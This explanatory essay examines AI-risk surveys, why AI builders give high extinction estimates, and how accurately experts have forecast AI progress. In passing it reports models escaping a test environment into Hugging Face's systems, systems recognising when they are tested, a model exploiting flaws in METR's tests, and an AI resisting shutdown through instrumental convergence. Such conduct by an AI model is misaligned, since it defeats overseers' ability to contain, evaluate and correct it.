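If everyone calls a 50 per cent chance "somewhat likely" and anything lower "not very likely", the median American's estimate is below 50 per cent. If everyone draws the line at 10 per cent instead, the median is below 10 per cent. The poll fits both cases equally well. In practice people draw the line in different places, and probably move it depending on the subject. A 10 per cent chance of rain is small, but many people would hesitate to call a 10 per cent chance of a plane crash unlikely.

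Answer options that use words instead of numbers are a particular problem when comparing experts with the public. Suppose both groups put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. If the public calls that "somewhat likely" and researchers call it "not very likely", a poll will show a gap between the groups even though their estimates are the same.

Survey designers can make phrases such as "unlikely" less ambiguous by attaching numbers to them. In some of its other questions, AI Impacts used "unlikely" for 10 to 40 per cent and "even chance" for 40 to 60 per cent. On that scale, the typical researcher's 5 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment would fall below "unlikely". A journalist could truthfully report that most AI researchers think this outcome very unlikely, or that most see at least a 1 in 20 chance of it.

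Verbal scales are still useful for tracking one population over time. If people keep using the phrases in much the same way, a rise in the share who say "somewhat likely" probably reflects a real change, even if nobody can say how large it is in percentage points.

### Do AI Impacts' questions presuppose doom?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, saw a "doomer" slant in AI Impacts' 2023 questions. He told Scientific American that part of his objection was that some questions asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could then support an alarming conclusion.

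Asking respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist can raise the figures. Suppose a researcher gives it a 50 per cent chance of existing, and an extremely bad outcome a 10 per cent chance if it does. The researcher's answer to the survey would be 10 per cent, but the chance that both things happen is only 5 per cent. Anyone who quotes the survey's results on good and bad long-run effects should therefore mention the assumption. The assumption does not affect the main question on extinction, which refers to "future AI advances".

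Dietterich's broader complaint was that the survey focused on how much people should worry. Grace replied in the same article that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey, but that other concerns should not be excluded. In her later post on the survey's methods, Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. The main extinction question came near the end.

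This is a good answer to the charge that the survey primed everyone to think about extinction from the start. It is less convincing as an answer to the concern that mentioning extinction at all affects responses, since the British results suggest that people take AI more seriously as a threat when a pollster mentions it. Comparing the half who saw everyday risks first with the other half would directly test how much the earlier questions mattered.

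The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But naming a cause does not necessarily lower the estimates. When AI Impacts specified loss of control as the cause, the median doubled.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research into each risk. Grace similarly describes the answers as rough estimates and says that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often better than acting on the exact numbers.

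### A forecast about other forecasters

Even the people who write a question can later misstate what they asked. LEAP's first report, published in 2025, originally said that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. The experts had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 when given the options slow, moderate and rapid.

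The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, sets out why these are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, she expects 90 per cent of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15 per cent to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best prediction of the panel's vote is then:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

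The original report would have presented this 30 per cent as her probability of rapid progress, but her actual probability is 20 per cent. Nobody can calculate one figure from the other without knowing how reliable she thinks the panel is.

The Forecasting Research Institute sensibly asked experts to predict the panel's votes because it can count those votes in 2030 and score the predictions, while people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. It corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, told titotal that the point did not greatly affect the report's results, which rested on many other questions.

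Correcting the report could not fix answers from people who had misread the question. It was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Members of the public also answered it and may have misread it more often, so a gap between their answers and the experts' could partly reflect how well each group understood the question. titotal recommends asking people directly for their own probability, then adding a separate, scorable question about the panel.

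Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the mistake, but the main complaint in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) was that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panellists who expected less had no slower option to choose, and those who were unsure may have taken this level of progress as a minimum.

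### What a fair comparison needs

Two surveys can ask versions of the same question and still not be comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' main question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent for AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and replaced typed numbers with a choice of ranges. Any of these differences could have raised the figure, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

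A fair comparison of experts and the public should meet these conditions:

- Both groups judge the same outcome, with a stated threshold and a deadline.
- They give their own probability in the same format, with room for answers far below 1 per cent. The survey explains the numbers to everyone, as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did when it told respondents that 50 per cent meant an event was as likely to happen as not.
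- For very unlikely outcomes, random halves of each group answer in different formats. If the public is above the experts in percentages but below them in odds, the survey has not established which group sees more risk.
- Both groups read the same introduction, answer the same earlier questions and make the same assumptions about how far AI will advance.
- They answer at about the same time, and the researchers compare medians with medians or means with means.

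LEAP's question about a limited disaster comes closest to a comparison free of wording effects, and the groups' medians were far from the tiny probabilities where the format experiment found a very large effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also gave voters and AI researchers identical questions, but they used only one format when they found that voters see a greater chance of extinction. Changing the format has moved the public's answers most on extinction, so that finding is less secure than the reversal on limited disasters.

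## Why might people who build AI rate its catastrophic risk so high?

People who build AI may rate its catastrophic risk highly partly because they can see how little control they have over it, and partly because some of them already feared AI when they chose the work. Financial motives explain less. The evidence is limited because most of it is statements by people who chose to speak out.

### The warnings of 2026

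On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had researched AI training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

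Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high". He said this in a video statement, one of several that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former AI company staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

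In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They warned that AI might start to improve faster than people could understand or control, but did not mention extinction, so someone could sign without thinking extinction was likely.

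These statements come from people who chose to make them, not from a survey. They also overlap, since Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda all appear on a copy of the July list saved by akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). During an earlier round of warnings in February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without serious harm to society. The statements show that some well-placed insiders give figures of 10 per cent or more, but not how common such figures are.

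Insiders might give such high figures because they are better informed than other people. For example, they may be worried by what they have seen in unreleased systems, in which case outsiders have reason to move towards their view. Insiders might also be biased, for example if they gain from sounding alarmed.

### No record of accidents

Nuclear engineers could estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from records of how often pumps, valves and operators failed, though their results were uncertain. AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and nobody can calculate the chance of one from the failure rates of an AI system's parts. People have to judge the risk by argument, often about systems that do not exist yet.

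The lack of data helps to explain why estimates vary so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1 per cent. The lack of data also affects what a figure means. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "10 per cent" can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

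But the lack of a record does not explain why some builders give high estimates instead of low ones. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no record either, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. Without data, people rely more on their starting assumptions, which also divided the sceptics from the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. Under this explanation, insiders are no better informed or more biased than anyone else.

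Evidence of smaller AI failures is accumulating. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. But the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of AI coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Neither result is enough to estimate the probability of extinction without further argument.

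### What insiders can see

Employees of AI companies see new systems before the public does. For example, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that AI systems now recognise when someone is testing them, calling this "just a daily fact" of working with them. If a system behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

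If people who build AI worry because of their inside knowledge, their concern should grow as they see more capable systems. Some statements fit this. In February 2026, Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, wrote of "finally" feeling the existential threat from AI. In September, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported by Chivers, 2026, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

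However, insiders gave similar warnings well before the systems of 2026 existed. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022, and their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that humans would lose control of AI and suffer extinction or disempowerment. Many of them worked at universities and had probably never used an unreleased system, so people can arrive at an estimate of 10 per cent without inside knowledge. Such knowledge may have done more to convince insiders that the danger is close than to raise their estimates of the risk.

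Much of what insiders cite is also public. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. Outsiders can judge that argument too, and they can interpret the same incidents differently. Newport attributes the summer's break-ins to a narrow type of system, in which agents have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for long periods without human supervision. He thinks companies should stop making such systems more powerful, but he doubts that the systems could become superintelligent.

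### Who chooses to build AI

Some people work at AI companies because they were already worried about AI. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, who signed the July statement, chose a career in AI safety because he believed highly capable AI could go very well or very badly for humanity. The worry of people like him may have little to do with what they have learned at work.

The pattern of signatures fits this explanation. These figures, from the evening of 28 July, appear in a post by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*:

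| Company | Signatures | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, which probably attracts people worried about AI. Its staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, although both companies build some of the most advanced systems. But Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders also signed, which may have encouraged their staff to do so. The totals include sales staff and recruiters, so the share of researchers who signed could be quite different.

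Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that the more senior the employees of AI companies are, the more concerned they tend to be. People may worry more as they learn more, but selection could also explain this pattern. Senior staff may have joined earlier, when a larger share of recruits came because of the risks. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that newer employees did not join for the company's mission. If he is right, senior staff could be more worried than junior staff even if nobody had changed their mind since joining. Surveying the same employees over several years would show whether their concern grows.

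Career choice can also lower insiders' average estimate of the risk. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, or resign as Coxon did, which leaves calmer colleagues behind. The effect probably differs between jobs, since safety teams probably attract worried people and other teams more confident ones. This selection makes agreement among insiders weaker evidence, but those who joined out of fear may still have had good reasons to be afraid.

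### Exposure to arguments

AI safety specialists rely on some ideas that other AI researchers have rarely studied. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI system whose goal is to run a factory cannot do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

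Field emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.)

The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that claims of catastrophic risk were overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Some experts must have agreed with statements from both clusters, because 77 per cent of the whole sample thought researchers should be concerned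 and 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated.

Experts who knew more about safety research were more likely to see AI as an agent. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but people who are already worried may also read more about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

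Field also tested whether arguments change experts' minds by randomly giving each expert one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Experts became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

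A longer event had a clearer effect on a public audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, compares their answers.

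| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The arguments had the most effect on people who knew little about them. The apparent fall among the ten self-described experts comes from only two of them. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

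People at AI companies have mostly heard these arguments already, so new exposure is unlikely to explain their current estimates. It could still explain how they first became worried. But people who knew the arguments well did not arrive at the event with higher estimates than newcomers, which suggests the effect doesn't last. This is weak evidence, since even the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Exposure could make people better informed or biased, depending on whether the arguments are sound, which neither study tested.

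### Money and careers

Some critics think talk of doom is advertising. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and fear may bring regulations that smaller competitors cannot afford. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned share sale that could have valued Anthropic at two trillion dollars. Axios reports that many people saw the post as a public relations disaster or calculated marketing.

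OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company helped shape the wording of the July statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore not simply a protest by staff. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing publicly and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. This is a reason to distrust companies' calls for regulation, but it also counts against the theory that OpenAI was spreading fear to get strict rules.

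The advertising theory does not fit Coxon well. He resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise its value. The employees who spoke to Palisade said their concerns were sincere, but they would say the same if they were marketing. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence, because university researchers, most of whom have no AI company's share price to protect, gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as researchers in industry.

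Commercial incentives can also push insiders to be reassuring, since customers and regulators want safe products. The Jerusalem Post reports that employees saw companies celebrate people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Earlier research found that toxicologists in industry saw less danger in chemicals than those in universities did. Field asked experts whether catastrophic risks were overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.6, academics 3.3 and safety researchers 1.6. Fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry, so the small difference between them and academics could be due to chance.

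Safety researchers have an incentive to rate the risk high, because their funding depends on others taking the danger seriously. Incentives therefore probably lead some insiders to overrate the risk and others to underrate it, depending on their jobs.

### Builders who do not understand their systems

AI developers train a model on large amounts of data, and its abilities come from billions of numbers that training adjusts. They do not write most of its behaviour themselves, whereas engineers design a reactor part by part. Marks wrote that nobody has a dependable method of aligning AI yet, and that existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Dotiwalla made the narrower point that researchers can test whether an AI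 behaves well but not whether it will continue to do so when it matters.

The strongest reason to think that insiders are better informed is that alignment researchers admit they have no reliable alignment method. They are the people most likely to know if one existed, and the admission does not make their employers look good. But a 10 per cent estimate also depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether it would try to harm people, and how governments would respond. Experience of training models gives insiders less of an advantage on those questions.

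The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern, the "certainty trough", in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. Scientists and engineers who test a technology themselves are fairly uncertain about it, because they know about the awkward results and the assumptions behind the tests. Managers and users who are committed to the technology but rely on other people's reports are the most certain. People who distrust the technology or favour a rival are the least certain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work therefore dips in the middle.

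The evidence from AI only partly fits MacKenzie's idea. In the 25 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, researchers at the leading companies took the idea of runaway AI progress more seriously than academics did. This is roughly what MacKenzie's idea predicts if academics are one step removed from the most advanced systems. Marks's remark about seniority fits less well, because senior staff may spend more time managing than testing.

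The trough also describes certainty, not danger. Someone who doubts that people can control AI will rate the risk of catastrophe higher, while someone who doubts that AI will become very powerful will rate it lower. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to ask developers, other AI professionals and outsiders how certain they are about both points.

### Builders who are not worried

Yann LeCun, the researcher with the estimate below 1 per cent, led AI research at Meta for many years and now runs his own AI company. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence just by growing larger. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals.

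The idea of instrumental convergence partly answers this, because a system could resist being switched off without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun replies that designers can build limits into a system's goals. Marks and Hubinger doubt that anyone yet knows how to do this reliably.

LeCun's company is developing an alternative to today's language models, so he has a professional reason to doubt them. In MacKenzie's terms, he is committed to a rival technology. A professional stake doesn't make LeCun wrong, or Hubinger, whose career is in AI safety.

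Other insiders take the danger seriously but are hopeful. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the July statement but opposes stopping AI development, and thinks alignment needs continual work rather than a single solution. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also signed. He thinks a real loss of control is possible, but does not know whether slowing AI development will ever be necessary.

Some of the most detailed objections come from outside the companies. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argued that AI systems which improve parts of their own software are still far from improving themselves without human help. He compares work on such systems to attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but nobody has got them to work together as a living cell. The comparison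 shows that progress on the parts does not guarantee success with the whole, but not that success is unlikely. AI has also advanced much faster than research on the origin of life.

Newport suspects that insiders' beliefs come from an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. If insiders took these beliefs from one another, their agreement would be weak evidence that the beliefs are true. But beliefs that spread this way can still be true, so Newport's technical argument about the limits of language models is stronger.

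### Scientists who warned before

Scientists in other fields have also warned about their own work. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, helped start the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In July 1945 he and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff reason much as Szilard did at the start, and try to build superintelligence first because they expect competitors to be less responsible.

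Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, and physicists could test much of the science before they built one. Biologists who began to combine DNA from different organisms in the 1970s had less evidence for judging the risks. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in some of these experiments because they feared creating new diseases. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

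The accidents they feared did not happen, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, later said the alarm had been unjustified. By 2004, the experts Savadori and colleagues surveyed saw less risk than the public in every application of biotechnology. Experts' alarm about a new technology can therefore fade as they gain experience with it.

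Two famous cases show that leading scientists with detailed knowledge of their field can give either correct or exaggerated warnings, but two cases are too few to show how often insiders' warnings are right. The biologists became calmer because years of contained experiments produced no disaster. AI developers can also learn from tests and small failures, but only if today's systems fail in the same ways as more capable ones would.

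## Which group has forecast AI more accurately so far?

AI specialists have predicted AI's progress somewhat better than superforecasters and the public, but nearly everyone underestimated it. The specialists' better record is a modest reason to trust them on how capable AI will become. It is a much weaker reason to trust them on the risk of catastrophe, which also depends on how people use AI and how well they guard against its dangers.

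### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. It gives the probability that each group had assigned to four results AI achieved:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
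| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each question, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. The same advances in language models led to all four results. If the results are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1.

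Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by a wider margin. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Their more accurate AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect experts' general optimism about their own fields.

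Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue.

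### Eighteen months of forecasts

In a more recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Todd is a writer who has argued since early 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

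| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own, well above the average in every LEAP group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
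| AI solving a famous unsolved maths problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026, if the result is confirmed |

The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. That would show that experts can be very wrong about their own field, even if they do better than others on average.

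Todd says that a reader who took company leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is stricter and tracks only prominent public predictions. By August 2026, five of its 12 predictions had been settled, and four of those had been too optimistic. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected it to make radiologists obsolete. Predictions that attract attention are often extreme, so this list probably makes insiders look worse than a random sample would.

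Some specialists who are very worried about AI also overestimated how fast it would progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, a development they expected in 12 months would take 16. That is a much smaller error than most forecasters made on FrontierMath, where Todd had not expected a score of 97 per cent until 2030.

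### How long a task AI can complete

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, allows a comparison of all three groups on one question, which asked for a forecast of METR's 80 per cent time horizon at the end of the year. This horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI model has a predicted 80 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

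The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours (public), 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

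The groups' medians were too close to show which understood AI better. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people it timed were unusually fast or slow. Mythos Preview's true horizon could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. The growth rate is more reliable because it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

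In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks to its set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80 per cent horizon has grown at that rate since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the superforecasters' median forecast.

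At the same rate, it would have passed eight hours in October 2026, earlier than any group's median date. The superforecasters' median of 2028 would be the closest, although they had underestimated AI more than the experts did in 2022. So a group's past errors are a poor guide to its next forecast, since it can learn from them.

People who know the measure well have also underestimated AI's progress on it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model's estimated horizon was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 12-hour estimate had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set contained few very long tasks. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's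 GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who noticed this could reasonably have doubted that AI's early pace of progress would last.

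Low forecasts may also be more accurate for ordinary work than for tests. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The tasks added in November include some that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only far shorter tasks in real research than in tests. Faisal reports that Naam estimates the 80 per cent horizon for real research at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

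### Calibration and rare events

A surprising result does not prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Forecasters are calibrated if, across many forecasts, about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Four related questions about AI are far too few to test calibration.

Comparing forecasters on rare events takes even more forecasts, and a short record can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Anna correctly forecasts 2 per cent every year, and Ben forecasts zero. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

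Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent each year. Anna forecasts 2 per cent and Ben forecasts zero, and each is scored by squared error, so a lower score is better. In a year without a disaster, Anna scores 0.02², or 0.0004, and Ben scores 0. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so Ben will probably have the better record after a decade even though Anna is right about the risk. If one disaster happens in those ten years, Anna has the better record, with a total of about 0.96 to Ben's 1.

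Similarly, in the tournament, the rule of always predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. A good score on such questions may show only that the period was quiet.

### From capability to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the tournament's most accurate participants had different views on long-term risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of each risk were close to zero, so they give no reason to favor participants with high estimates of AI risk over those with low ones, or the reverse.

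One reason is that the risk depends on more than capability. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the Institute's 2023 project largely agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100, but they disagreed widely about the risk. Both groups could therefore be equally accurate about capability while at least one was badly wrong about the risk.

Still, people who underestimated AI's progress have some reason to raise their estimates of the risk. In LEAP, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent with slow progress and 5 per cent with rapid progress. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance would put the overall risk at 1.8 per cent (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). If AI's recent progress convinced them that rapid progress has a 60 per cent chance, their estimate would rise to 3.4 per cent.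 Even that large a shift doesn't quite double their estimate, while the tournament's specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of about seven on the same outcome.

A second problem is that AI catastrophe has no base rate, meaning a record of how often similar events have happened before. Someone forecasting a test score, by contrast, can extend the trend from last year's results. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions about politics and world affairs, where they could usually find earlier cases.

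AI systems that make forecasts have a similar problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how the systems' accuracy declines on less traditional ones. His example is the conditional question of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many questions about AI risk are also conditional, such as what would happen if AI became much more capable or governments adopted new rules.

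Warnings can also change the outcome. If a forecast of disaster leads companies to add safeguards and no disaster follows, the forecast may look wrong even though it was reasonable at the time. Programmers spent years repairing computers before the millennium bug could affect them, and few serious failures followed. That could mean the warnings were exaggerated or that the repairs worked. Forecasters can avoid some of this ambiguity by giving separate probabilities of disaster with and without new safeguards, but only one of the two forecasts can be checked.

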